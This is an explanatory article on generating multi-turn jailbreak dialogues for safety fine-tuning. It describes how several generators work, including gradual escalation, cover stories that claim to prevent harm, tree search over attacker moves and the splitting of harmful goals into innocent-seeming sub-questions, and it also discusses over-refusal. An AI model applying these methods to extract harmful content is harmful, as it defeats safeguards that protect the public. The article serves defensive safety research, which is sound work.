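# Synthetic multi-turn attack dialogues as safety fine-tuning data

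## Why conversations defeat safety training built on single requests

Synthetic multi-turn attack dialogues are conversations, written by language models, in which a simulated user tries to get harmful content out of an AI assistant over several messages. Researchers add safe replies to these conversations and train an assistant on the result, hoping that it will respond safely when a real user tries the same thing. The technique addresses a weakness in many chat models, which refuse a harmful request made outright but comply when the user spreads it over a conversation. They do this largely because of how they learned to refuse.

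A language model pretrained on large amounts of text does not reliably refuse any kind of request. Developers train it to refuse through safety fine-tuning, a further round of training on a much smaller set of examples. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method as pairing harmful queries with refusals, and calls it widely adopted in industry. In its simplest form, each example contains one question and one answer. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce the given answer. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses a preferred and a rejected answer to the same prompt, and makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Reinforcement learning (RL) has the model write its own answers, scores them, and makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

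A model applies what it learns from such pairs to some other questions, but not to all. According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), refusal spreads from the toxic prompts in the training set to other prompts that the model treats as similar. This is useful when the new prompt is also toxic, but when it only sounds toxic, the model refuses a safe request, an error known as over-refusal. The same mechanism suggests that a message that looks like an ordinary question is unlikely to trigger a refusal, whatever the user means to do with the answer, because it has little in common with the training prompts.

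### A request spread over five turns

The table below sketches a conversation that exploits this gap. A turn here is one user message and the assistant's reply, and the seed behaviour is the harmful goal behind the whole conversation.

| Turn | The user's message | How it looks on its own |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Background question about a field | Ordinary |
| 2 | Question about a well-known past case | Ordinary |
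| 3 | Follow-up on a detail in the assistant's last answer | Ordinary |
| 4 | Request for more precision about that detail | Ambiguous |
| 5 | Request to combine the earlier answers | Harmful only in light of turns 1 to 4 |

A conversation like this is a multi-turn attack. An attack dialogue is a multi-turn attack stored with the assistant's replies for training or testing.

By turn 5, the assistant's input includes four earlier questions and four of its own answers, which no single-request training example contains. *Trajectory Return Attribution and Contrastive Erasure for Multi-Turn Safety* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal version of this problem for preference training such as DPO. The training loss depends only on a fixed set of prompts and replies, so two models can reach exactly the same loss even if one replies safely at every turn of a long conversation and the other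 replies unsafely at every turn. This is a worst-case result that assumes nothing about how well the training prompts cover the conversations that follow. It shows that the training loss alone can't guarantee safe replies in long conversations, but experiments are needed to measure how badly real models behave.

### Attacker, target, judge and the attack success rate

In the usual experiment, an attacker model writes the user's messages, the model under test (the target) answers them, and a judge, normally a third model, scores the answers for harm. Researchers then report the attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of seed behaviours for which the judge finds harmful content in the target's answers within a stated number of attempts and turns.

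The name "attack success rate" (ASR) is slightly misleading because the metric usually counts goals met rather than attacks that succeed, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. An attacker who fails nine times and succeeds on the tenth can get full credit for that goal. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, at least one of K attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. The chance of failure grows similarly over the turns of a conversation. Li and colleagues show that if a target that has not yet failed has at least probability p of failing at each turn, a conversation of T turns contains a failure with probability at least 1 − (1 − p)^T.

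Small numbers make the point. Suppose a target has a 5% chance of failing at any given turn, independently of the others. One attempt of one turn gives an ASR of 5%. One attempt of five turns gives 23%, and ten attempts of five turns each give 92%, from the same target. Nor is the effect confined to arithmetic. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 plain requests, with no attack applied, to Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat and sampled 50 replies to each at a very random setting. Counting a request as a success if any reply to it was harmful, they measured an ASR of 83%. (Some of the 160 requests, they add, were not really harmful, which is a separate problem with the number.)

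An ASR therefore means little without its attack budget. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) clearly states its budget as one attempt per seed behaviour, often written ASR@1, and at most five turns. In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of a smaller budget. They ran five published multi-turn attacks on 159 harmful behaviours, first allowing up to 50 exchanges with the target, then at most ten with no restarts. Against Llama-3-8B, the ASR of X-Teaming (a generator whose dialogues also serve as training data) fell from 76.6% to 45.3%. The ASR of Crescendo, which relies less on restarts, fell only from 61.0% to 57.9%.

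The choice of judge can matter even more. When Zhang and colleagues counted only the successes on which three judges agreed, the FITD attack's ASR on that same model dropped from 93.1% to 25.2%. Under this stricter count, X-Teaming with its full budget still succeeded on 37.7% of behaviours against OpenAI's GPT-5.

Judge errors also make it harder to compare a model before and after safety training. In the simplest case, with one attempt per goal, Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected ASR as TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α). Here α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of harmful replies that the judge flags, and FPR is the share of safe replies that it wrongly flags. If the FPR is 10%, a model that never fails will have a measured ASR of about 10%. Two systems with the same true rate can also have different measured rates, even if the judge's overall accuracy is the same on both. In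 their worked example, both systems have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the measured rates are 60% and 46%.

### What happens to refusals as a conversation goes on

*Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs* (Singhania, Dupuy and colleagues at Amazon, 2025) measured the effect of conversation in seven languages. The researchers assembled 1,485 opening messages, most of them machine-written. The open model Mixtral-8x7B then wrote four follow-ups to each in response to the target's replies, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the results. For the four larger targets, all models from 2024, the attack success rate (ASR) in English rose from 21% after the first turn to 36% after the fifth. The paper reports this 15-point increase in relative terms, as models being on average 71% more vulnerable after a five-turn conversation in English. With two small Llama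 models included, the rates are 23.6% and 40.9%. After five turns in Japanese, the ASR for the four larger models was 62%, nearly three times the English first-turn rate.

The 71% increase shows that a first-turn test would have missed about two fifths of the English conversations that eventually produced a violation. It does not show that the targets became more likely to produce violations as the conversation went on. This ASR is cumulative, meaning that a conversation counts as a success from its first violation onwards, so the curve cannot fall. If every turn had carried an independent 21% risk, the ASR after five turns would have been 69%, well above the 36% observed. Presumably some openings led to a violation at once and others had little chance of ever doing so. The absolute ASRs are less certain. They were four to five times lower with Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, as judge,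 but a manual review suggested that this classifier was missing many real violations.

Singhania and colleagues suspect that safety data consists mostly of short English conversations, though they infer this from the curves rather than the data. Their finding about early refusals is more directly relevant to what to train. Across all six models and seven languages, the target refused in its first reply in 29% of conversations. Only 6.6% of those conversations led to a violation by turn five, compared with 54.7% of conversations overall. They explain that the refusal stays in the context and influences later replies. Another possible explanation is that blunt openings attract refusals and may also be a poor way to start an attack. In *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) held the final question fixed and changed only the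 conversation before it. They found that compliance varied with that history and fell when it contained a refusal.

*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, September 2026) avoids the cumulative count by scoring every reply separately and continuing after the first unsafe one. Salmani and Lewis tested three open-weight models on two harmful prompts, one seeking specialised medical advice and the other information about building weapons. A second copy of the target model played a persistent user, so neither side had the stronger model, and Llama Guard 4 labelled each reply safe or unsafe.

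The researchers ran the experiment at two lengths. In the short version, each side wrote two alternative messages at every turn, which produced a tree of 2,048 complete conversations. They built ten of these trees for each model and prompt. The long version used 2,500 unbranched conversations per model and prompt. "Depth" counts the messages from both sides after the opening prompt, so depth 11 is the assistant's sixth reply and depth 101 is its 51st.

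| Model | Prompt | Safe at 1st reply | Safe at 6th reply | Safe at 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

On the weapons prompt, all three models gave a safe first reply every time. At the sixth reply, between 39% and 48% of their answers were unsafe. These rates count each reply separately, so having more chances to fail cannot by itself explain the increase.

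More openly harmful messages from the user do not seem to explain the decline either. In the long conversations, Llama Guard rated the simulated user's messages safe more often as time went on, while the assistant's replies kept getting worse. Salmani and Lewis read this as a sign that the accumulated history matters, but they say explicitly that they have not isolated a cause. Repetition, length and the assistant's earlier concessions all increase together. A message rated safe may also pursue the harmful goal indirectly. The study used only two prompts, three fairly small models and one judge, so it shows that the decline can happen, but not how common it is.

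It also differs slightly from the five-turn sketch above, because its harmful request comes first and the user then keeps pressing. *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn attacks, is a closer comparison for requests that start out looking harmless. With one attempt each, its dialogues exposed more failures than single adversarial prompts that another generator wrote for the same harmful intents.

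### Training on the conversations themselves

If refusals learned from single requests fail in conversation, the natural remedy is to add conversations to the training data. People can write them, but slowly and at some expense, whereas attacker models built for testing already generate them in bulk. The method examined here reuses that output. Developers generate attack dialogues from a list of seed behaviours, supply safe replies for the assistant, and fine-tune the target model on the result.

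Li, Li and colleagues propose an alternative to training on conversations. They show that a low preference loss on single prompts does not guarantee safety in conversations, but they still train only on single requests, using an objective that weights individual tokens (words or pieces of words) within each reply. Across five open-weight models and seven multi-turn attacks, they report a mean ASR of 29.0%, compared with 52.8% for previous methods. They object that conversation data covers only the strategies represented in its dialogues. This objection is serious, although their own method still has a high failure rate.

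Bhardwaj and Poria (2023) made an early attempt at conversation data in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models using Chain of Utterances for Safety-Alignment*. In their method, Red-Instruct, they had ChatGPT write both sides of the dialogue and then fine-tuned a smaller model on the result. From 1,960 harmful questions, they collected 9,536 "blue" conversations of about seven turns each, in which a user character approaches the question indirectly and the assistant character stays safe and helpful. They then used a jailbreak prompt to make ChatGPT rewrite the assistant's side harmfully, producing 7,356 "red" counterparts.

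They fine-tuned Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, on this material mixed with ordinary chat data. One version learned to reproduce the blue replies. The other did the same, but its first 200 steps also pushed it away from the red replies. On 200 harmful questions wrapped in their own jailbreak prompt, the original Vicuna had an ASR of 87.5%, the blue version 76.5% and the blue-and-red version 85.5%. A control model with extra training on only ordinary chat data had an ASR of 86.0%, so extra training alone does not explain the blue version's improvement.

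The red data did more harm than good in this experiment. Bhardwaj and Poria report that it made training unstable, and that pushing the model too hard away from harmful replies left it unable to produce text at all. When they asked the 200 questions plainly, the blue-and-red version failed on 5.0% of them, twice the rate of the original model. The main test was a single message laid out as a dialogue, so the attacker could not react to the fine-tuned model's replies. The experiment therefore did not test the situation the conversations were meant to prepare the model for.

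## How attack dialogues are generated

Red-Instruct had ChatGPT write both sides of each conversation, but most later generators divide the work among an attacker, a target and a judge. The details vary a good deal, but the sequence of steps is much the same:

1. Researchers assemble a list of seed behaviours, usually from an existing dataset of harmful requests.
2. A planning model takes one seed and outlines a route to it from a harmless opening.
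3. The attacker writes the user's next message.
4. The target replies, or another model writes a reply on its behalf. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the conversation reaches its goal or its turn limit.
5. A judge scores the replies for harm, either after every turn or at the end.
6. A filter uses the scores to decide which conversations to keep.
7. The pipeline stores each remaining conversation with its seed, and a model writes the safe reply for training.

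*MUSE* (Yan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes steps 3 and 4 as a loop. At turn t, the attacker samples a message x(t) given the seed q and the conversation so far, c(t−1). The target then samples a reply y(t) given c(t−1) and x(t), but not q. Appending x(t) and y(t) to c(t−1) gives c(t), which is used in the next turn.

The choice of seed requests shapes the data. *X-Teaming* (Rahman, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) built XGuard-Train, a dataset of about 30,000 dialogues, from harmful requests sampled so that each kind of harm kept its share from the source. *Red Queen* (Jiang, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) instead drew equally from 14 categories of BeaverTails, a safety dataset that includes questions a model should not answer. It clustered the questions, kept 100 representative ones per category, and used GPT-4o to reduce each to the harmful action behind it. After a manual check, this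 gave 1,400 distinct actions.

### Actor networks and self-talk: SafeMTData

SafeMTData comes from ActorBreaker, a generator first called ActorAttack. Ren, Li and colleagues (2024) describe it in *LLMs know their vulnerabilities*, which uses the later name. It draws on the sociologist Bruno Latour's actor-network theory, which treats everything as part of a web of relationships between people and things. ActorBreaker defines six types of "actor" by their role in harmful content: creation, execution, distribution, reception, facilitation and regulation. An actor can be a person, a book, a news outlet or a social movement. In one of the paper's examples, the goal concerns illegal gun sales and the actor is a gun dealer, who counts as a distributor.

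For each seed, the attacker model fills in a small tree, with the seed at the root, the six types below it and named actors as the leaves. It then picks an actor and plans a chain of topics from that actor to the goal. Finally, it writes a series of questions that follow the chain, at most five in the paper's main tests.

The attacker writes both sides of the conversation, a method Ren and colleagues call self-talk. After each question, it predicts the target's reply, adds the prediction to the conversation and writes the next question in response. This assumes that models trained on similar data give similar answers to ordinary questions, so a conversation prepared with predicted replies should also work on a real model.

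The prepared questions mostly work on real targets. On HarmBench, a standard benchmark of harmful behaviours, their mean attack success rate across five targets was 72.7%. An optional revision step raised this to 81.2%, adding only 4 points on GPT-4o but 13 on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. During revision, a judge reads each real reply. If the target does not recognise the actor, the generator abandons the conversation. If the target refuses, the generator removes the question, rewrites it in milder terms and tries again, up to a set number of retries. Without revision, a stored dialogue may also be slightly incoherent, because a question can refer to something that only the imagined answer mentioned.

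Using all six actor types also appears to raise the ASR. Against GPT-4o, creation actors alone had an ASR of 44%, while all six types together had 80%. But Ren and colleagues sampled three actors per type, so the full set also had six times as many attempts. Extra attempts of any type would presumably have produced some of the increase.

The training set starts from 600 harmful instructions taken from the data for Circuit Breaker, an earlier safety-training method. WizardLM-2-8x22B attacked DeepSeek's chat model, which also wrote the refusals, with the aim of producing three successful conversations per instruction. The paper reports 1,680 dialogues in the main text and 1,000 in an appendix. The larger figure is probably the size of the final set, because it is close to the 1,800 dialogues that 600 instructions could yield and matches the label on the larger of the paper's two fine-tuned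 models.

### Escalation from the target's replies: Crescendo

With self-talk, the attacker can draft a whole conversation before the target sees any of it. Crescendo instead builds each message on what the target has just written. *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) introduces Crescendomation, a tool that automates the method. It takes a task as input and needs only to exchange messages with the target through an API.

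GPT-4 plays the attacker. Its instructions describe the general method and include examples of successful attacks. GPT-4 writes an opening question, receives the target's reply and summarizes it. It then uses the reply and summary to write the next question, and the process repeats. Later questions can refer back to text the target produced, so they don't need to state the goal explicitly.

This ties the dialogue closely to one target model. Another model would probably answer the first question differently, and the second question might then no longer follow from the answer. The examples in the attacker's instructions may also make the dialogues less varied. Ren and colleagues ran Crescendo three times on the same goal and found that the openings all took much the same approach.

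Across five targets, Crescendo sent an average of 11.8 messages to the target per goal, and ActorBreaker sent 8.7. This comparison somewhat favours ActorBreaker because it leaves out the calls that the attacker makes to itself during self-talk.

### Planning, retrying and scoring: X-Teaming and XGuard-Train

X-Teaming also reacts to a live target, but it starts from a plan. For each seed, a planner (GPT-4o) writes 50 plans in five batches of ten. It receives its earlier plans as input to each new batch, which discourages repetition. Each plan specifies a persona for the user, a context, a general approach and a topic for each phase of the conversation. In the standard configuration, the generator picks ten of the 50 at random and runs each as a separate conversation of at most seven turns.

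The attacker (Qwen-2.5-32B) writes each message from the current phase of the plan and the conversation so far. A verifier, also GPT-4o, scores the target's reply from 1 for a refusal or an irrelevant answer to 5 for full compliance. A score of 5 ends the conversation as a success. Otherwise, the conversation moves to the next phase unless the score has fallen. If it has, an optimiser rewrites the message using TextGrad, a method that revises text in response to written criticism, and retries the same phase up to four times. If the plan runs out before the conversation reaches its turn limit, the planner adds more phases.

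Suppose the first three replies score 2, 3 and 2. The drop triggers the optimiser, and the reply to the rewritten message scores 3, so the conversation continues, having used four of its seven turns. The attacker's working history keeps only the best exchange from each phase, so its scores are 2, 3 and 3. A separate log records every attempt. A dataset built from the working history would therefore omit the refusals and rephrasings that a real attacker would leave in the chat, and its conversations would be smoother than the ones that took place.

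Rahman and colleagues tested how retries affect attacks on a Llama-3-8B model that they had already fine-tuned on SafeMTData. With ten plans and seven turns, the ASR was 70.7% without retries, 92.7% with one, 97.6% with two and 90.2% with three or four. All these figures are multiples of 1/41, which suggests that the test contained only 41 goals. The apparent drop after two retries would then be three goals, while the rise from the first retry would be nine, which is harder to put down to chance.

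The seeds for XGuard-Train were 10,000 plainly worded harmful requests from WildJailbreak, another safety dataset. The planner wrote two to five plans for each seed, and the attacker ran them against GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3. This produced 30,695 dialogues, about three per seed, with an average of 5.10 turns, compared with 5.08 in SafeMTData. The XGuard-Train paper describes its dataset as 20 times larger than SafeMTData, but SafeMTData has 1,680 dialogues, so the ratio is about 18. The paper also counts 13 risk categories, although its table of sample seeds lists 15.

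The three targets were fairly easy to attack. In the paper's attack tests, a success took an average of 1.3 plans against DeepSeek V3, 1.6 against GPT-4o and 2.2 against Gemini 2.0 Flash. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for which the researchers allowed a larger search, took 11.0. Using easy targets reduces the compute needed to generate dialogues, but it also means that relatively few of the stored dialogues took a long search to find.

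### Searching a tree of conversations: MUSE

X-Teaming runs each plan as a separate conversation. MUSE arranges its conversations in a tree, so it can continue a promising opening in several ways. Each node is the conversation so far, and each branch is a possible next move by the attacker. A move can bring in facts or people related to the goal, break the goal into smaller questions, or place the question in a professional or fictional setting.

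After each exchange, MUSE sends the target the original harmful question, with the conversation so far as context. It leaves this question and its answer out of the continuing conversation. GPT-4o rates the answer from 1 (very unsafe) to 10 (very safe). A rating below 5 counts as a successful attack and earns a reward of 1, and any other rating earns 0.

The search chooses its next move by Monte Carlo tree search, a method also common in game-playing programs. From a given point in the conversation, it picks the move a with the highest value of

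Q(a)/N(a) + λ√(ln N / N(a))

where Q(a) is the total reward from conversations that used the move, N(a) is the number of times the search has tried it, and N is the number of visits to that point. The first term favours moves that have worked. The second favours moves that the search has rarely tried, and λ sets the balance between them.

For example, let λ be 1 and suppose the search has visited a point ten times. One move has succeeded in three of six attempts, which gives 0.50 + 0.62 = 1.12. Another has succeeded in one of three attempts, which gives 0.33 + 0.88 = 1.21. A third has failed in its only attempt, which gives 0 + 1.52 = 1.52. The search tries the third move again, because one failure is weak evidence against it.

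In the finished tree, the ratio Q(a)/N(a) estimates how often conversations that pass through a given point end in success. If six of eight such conversations succeeded, the ratio is 0.75. Yan and colleagues store the successful endings and any "high-risk" points where the ratio exceeds a threshold, even if the reply at that point was harmless. The threshold is unclear because an appendix sets it to 5, but the ratio cannot exceed 1 when rewards are 0 or 1. The figure is either a mistake or refers to some other quantity.

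The seeds for the training data came from BeaverTails, and Llama-3-8B was the only target. In the attack tests, the attacker was a 30-billion-parameter "uncensored" model, one without the usual training to refuse. Replacing it with a 7-billion-parameter model reduced the ASR against Llama-3-8B on another benchmark, JailbreakBench, from 22.2% to 15.4%, so a search algorithm evidently does not make up for a weak attacker.

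### Filling in fixed scenarios: Red Queen

Red Queen involves no search at all. Llama-3.1-70B wrote scenarios in which the user claims to be preventing harm that someone else is planning. Five types of scenario depend on the user's occupation and five on a personal relationship. With versions of different lengths, they make 40 templates. Inserting each of the 1,400 harmful actions into each template gives 56,000 dialogues. (Ten scenarios in versions of one, three, four and five turns would make exactly 40, so the total apparently includes the single-message versions.)

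The template includes the assistant's earlier replies, so the target model writes only the last one. Generation therefore takes very little compute, but the target cannot refuse partway through the dialogue. Everything before the final reply is the same for every target model.

In tests by Jiang and colleagues, the cover story contributed more to the attack's success than the conversation format did. On GPT-4o, the cover story had an ASR of 65% in a single message and 88% over three turns. Repeating a plain request over three turns, without the cover story, had an ASR of about 1%. On Llama-3-8B, the three-turn version of the attack did worse than the single message, with an ASR of 13% compared with 37%. A model trained on these dialogues may therefore learn to recognise one kind of cover story more than it learns to follow a conversation.

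The researchers built their training set, Red Queen Guard, by sampling 20 successful attacks for each combination of 40 templates and 14 harm categories, for a total of 11,200 examples. Llama-3.1-405B generated the safe replies.

### What the training data inherits

The table compares the four generators whose developers turned the output into training data.

| Generator | Source of the assistant's replies | Conversations kept | Reported effort |
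|---|---|---|---|
| ActorBreaker | DeepSeek's chat model | Successful attacks | 8.7 messages to the target per goal |
| X-Teaming | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3 | Successful attacks; treatment of failures unclear | About 4 turns and 1.3 to 2.2 plans per success |
| MUSE | Llama-3-8B | Successful endings and high-risk points | 12.1 model calls per success |
| Red Queen | Template, except for the last reply | Successful attacks | One reply per attempt |

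The effort figures come from attack tests, not dataset production, and they measure different things. Still, Red Queen clearly takes the least effort. At its overall ASR, one success takes about 1.2 attempts on GPT-4o and about five on Llama-3-8B, and each attempt needs only one reply from the target. The other generators need a reply at every turn, plus calls to the attacker and usually to a judge.

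Costs are hard to estimate more precisely because the same generator can have very different success rates in different papers. Ren and colleagues report an ASR of 79.0% for their generator against Llama-3-8B on HarmBench, but Yan and colleagues measured 14.0% with the same generator, model and benchmark. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the two figures are 78.5% and 1.0%. The teams gave the judge different scoring instructions, and their attack budgets may also have differed. A developer who budgets for data using the higher figure could end up with far fewer dialogues than planned.

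Keeping only successful attacks also limits the data to one target's weaknesses. If the target reliably resists some line of attack, the training set will contain no examples of it, even if the model being trained is vulnerable to it. The filter can also distort the mix of topics. In the X-Teaming tests, attacks on Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded for every cybercrime goal but for only 65% of the goals in the benchmark's "harmful" category, so keeping only the successes would tilt the data towards cybercrime. Red Queen Guard avoids this by taking the same number of successes from every category, and Yan and colleagues report that the mix of categories in their generated data matches that of BeaverTails. Using several targets, as XGuard-Train does, should also help if their weaknesses differ.

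Failed attacks could be useful too, since they show a target model declining at the right moment. SafeMTData and Red Queen Guard leave them out. Rahman and colleagues say they replaced the harmful replies in successful attacks for XGuard-Train, but don't say whether they discarded the failed attacks or kept them with their original refusals. MUSE comes closest to using the whole search, because its high-risk points include turns before anything harmful had happened.

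#### Errors of the judge

The filter depends on the judge's accuracy. If the judge misses a harmful reply, the dataset loses a useful dialogue. The judge can also flag a safe reply as harmful, in which case the pipeline may replace a good answer with a refusal, and training on that example could encourage over-refusal.

For Red Queen, the main problem was that judges missed harmful replies. Three people labelled 100 of its attacks and agreed on all of them. Jiang and colleagues tried four existing judges on the same sample. GPT-4o with a scoring prompt from earlier work missed 72% of the harmful replies, so the team would have lost that much of its usable material by relying on it. Llama Guard missed 75%. The replies often came with a warning that the content was fictional, which seems to be why the judges missed them. With a new prompt that asked about detailed plans, Llama-3-70B missed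 6% and raised no false alarms.

For ActorBreaker, Ren and colleagues compared several judges with the majority vote of ten human annotations per item. The attack success rate against Llama-3-8B was 80% according to the human vote, 74% according to GPT-4o, 58% according to Llama Guard 2, and 100% according to OpenAI's moderation tool. The choice of judge could nearly double the number of dialogues that pass the filter. GPT-4o's rates were also within 6 points of the human rates on the other two target models, although similar rates do not guarantee agreement on individual dialogues.

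The MUSE judge agreed with human labels on 88.8% of 500 replies. Yan and colleagues also report an F1 score of 88.0%, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. These figures imply that the judge correctly flagged about 41% of the replies as unsafe. Between none and about a fifth of the replies it flagged were actually safe, depending on how many of its errors were false alarms. The researchers used the same 500 replies to support their choice of cut-off, so accuracy on new data may be a little lower.

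Search makes false successes more likely, since every extra reply is another chance for the judge to err. Suppose the target's replies are all safe, but the judge wrongly gives a top score to 2% of them, independently each time. A seven-turn conversation then has a 13% chance of ending in a false success, and ten such conversations for the same seed have a 76% chance of producing at least one. X-Teaming's optimiser may also find replies that the verifier overrates, because it rewrites messages to raise the verifier's score. In the X-Teaming tests, GPT-4o's verdicts matched those of HarmBench's own classifier 84.5% of the time on average, so there may have been some overrated replies for the optimiser to find.

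### Keeping training seeds out of the tests

A model fine-tuned on a benchmark's goals may do well on that benchmark only because it has seen those goals before, so most of these projects take training seeds and test goals from different sources. SafeMTData uses instructions from the Circuit Breaker data, filtered to avoid overlap with HarmBench. MUSE trains on goals from BeaverTails and tests on HarmBench. XGuard-Train takes its seeds from WildJailbreak, while X-Teaming's main attack tests use HarmBench. Rahman and colleagues also used HarmBench's validation goals to choose the generator's settings, such as the number of turns and plans, and kept the test goals for the final attack results.

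Separate sources make overlap less likely but do not rule it out. Two datasets can contain the same harmful goal in different words, which an exact text comparison would miss. A stricter check would compare the goals by meaning and remove close matches, but the account of how XGuard-Train was built does not mention one.

Red Queen Guard has a weaker separation between training and test data. Jiang and colleagues test their fine-tuned models on 5,539 dialogues, about 10% of the original attack data, which they exclude from training. But both sets come from the same 40 templates, and each template appears 280 times in the training data, with 20 examples for each of 14 categories. The test can therefore measure whether the model recognises a familiar scenario with a different harmful action, but not how it handles a scenario it has never seen.

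## Harmful requests split into harmless-looking questions

The generators described so far need a judge to find the harmful reply that shows where an attack succeeded. Some multi-turn attacks never produce a harmful reply. In a decomposition attack, the attacker splits the goal into sub-questions that an assistant could reasonably answer, then combines the answers to get the harmful result. MUSE and similar generators can plan such splits, but they still count an attack as successful only when the target gives a harmful answer.

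Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) describe an automated version in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*. An attacker model writes a batch of sub-questions, sends them to the target and extracts the useful part of each answer. It can use what it extracted to write another batch. At the end, it answers the original question itself.

Crescendo and other escalating attacks also start harmlessly, but they are meant to produce a reply that is harmful on its own, which an output filter could block. Decomposition needs no such reply, so Glukhov and colleagues measure how much the attacker learns. If the attacker's model assigns probability p₀ to the correct answer to a forbidden question before the attack and p₁ after it, the leakage is p₁ × log(p₁/p₀). With natural logarithms, a rise from 0.1 to 0.9 scores 1.98, while a rise from 0.001 to 0.009 scores only 0.02. Both are ninefold increases, but after the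 second the attacker's model still gives the correct answer a probability below 1%.

The researchers tested decomposition attacks on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry, with Llama Guard 3 filtering the target model's inputs and outputs. With Mistral-7B as the attacker, decomposition had a leakage score of 0.95 on the biology questions, compared with 0.43 for PAIR, a method that repeatedly rewrites a single prompt. The filter raised an average of 0.34 flags per decomposition attack and 1.15 per PAIR attack. On the chemistry questions, decomposition's advantage over PAIR with the same attacker was small enough to be due to chance.

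### Two conversations with the same first four questions

*Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who wants to sell fake concert tickets. The person asks about ticket security features, home printing, resale sites and photos for online listings. An honest user could ask about all of these too.

| Turn | Fan with a spare ticket | Seller of fake tickets |
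|---|---|---|
| 1 | Security features on tickets | Same question |
| 2 | Printing images at home | Same question |
| 3 | Photos for an online listing | Same question |
| 4 | How resale sites work | Same question |
| 5 | How to reassure a buyer that the ticket is real | How to combine the earlier answers to sell copies, or no question at all |

If the forger asks for help at turn 5, the purpose becomes clear and the conversation becomes an ordinary escalation. A more careful forger stops at turn 4. The assistant has then received the same text from both users, so no training can teach it to treat them differently. If one in 200 people who ask these four questions were a forger, refusing at turn 4 would inconvenience 199 honest people for each forger, who would already have three of the answers.

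This makes the conversation hard to label. In the data that Liao and colleagues use to test their defence, an underlying goal and all its sub-questions share one label, "harmful" or "benign", but fine-tuning needs a reply to a particular message. If a developer replaces all four answers with refusals, the model learns to refuse questions about home printing, and if the developer keeps the answers, it learns nothing about the attack.

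Later turns can also make a conversation look safer. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) is a benchmark of conversations that open with a suspicious-sounding request from a user whose real aim is harmless. In one version, at least one later message reveals that aim. In the other, the user only pushes back, rephrases or adds nothing of substance. Pairs like these would be useful in training because the topic stays the same while the evidence about purpose changes. But a user with a harmful aim can also claim a harmless one, so a stated purpose shouldn't determine the label by itself.

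### What each choice of label teaches

One option is to write dialogues in which the model answers the early questions and refuses the last. This teaches the model that the conversation so far can make an ordinary question unsafe. It could also teach the model to refuse that question everywhere, or to become suspicious of long conversations. To prevent this, the training data would need harmless conversations in which the same question gets a normal answer. Even if the model refuses at the right point, the attacker still has the earlier answers.

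Another option is to answer every sub-question but refuse to combine the answers. Honest users lose very little this way, and the model learns to consider what a requested summary or plan would amount to, even when it contains no new information. But attackers may not need the model to combine the answers for them. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that scored near chance on the paper's biology questions. Qwen split each question into parts and combined a stronger model's answers. With GPT-5 as the stronger model, this produced the correct answer 45.3% of the time. Asking GPT-5 directly did so only 1.3% of the time, mainly because it refused.

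The assistant could also explain the general idea but leave out specifics that would help with misuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) proposes training that focuses on the safety of the output. One of its grading prompts classifies the intent behind the user's last message, in the context of the conversation, as benign, unclear or malicious. The "unclear" category includes a request for code that would recover the user's own account but could also be used to break into someone else's. Most questions split from a harmful request would presumably fall into this category, and a less detailed answer seems a reasonable default for them.

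Several partial answers can still add up to a complete one. Liao and colleagues split each of 600 harmful goals into five sub-questions and put them to eight target models. Another model, with its refusals removed, then combined each target model's answers. GPT-5.2 had the highest rate of partial refusals, at 19.2%, but refused outright only 1.8% of the time, and its combined answers were still about as useful for the harmful goals as the other models' answers. DeepSeek's chat model refused outright 11.1% of the time, and its combined answers were comparatively less harmful. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive. Still, a developer who chooses less detailed answers should check what they reveal together.

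### Datasets of decomposed requests

*MoCHA* (Wahed, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) provides decomposed conversations about malicious code for fine-tuning, in 13 categories such as ransomware and keyloggers. DeepSeek-R1 split harmful coding requests into two to five subtasks, producing 3,601 multi-turn prompts. It also labelled each turn as benign, slightly suspicious, highly suspicious or malicious, according to the combined effect of the subtasks so far. These labels directly address the labelling problem, although they come from the same model that wrote the attacks. The user's messages are also fixed in advance, so they don't respond to the target's replies.

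Before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B rejected multi-turn prompts 54.1 percentage points less often than single-turn ones. Wahed and colleagues then fine-tuned nine open models on 10,084 examples, some of them single-turn attacks, and 10,000 ordinary coding tasks. The 14B model's average rejection rate on two test sets rose from 49.0% to 79.8%. On the test set for logic bombs, a category missing from the training data, it rose from 38.0% to 71.0%. These rates combine single-turn and multi-turn prompts, so the gain on split requests alone is unclear.

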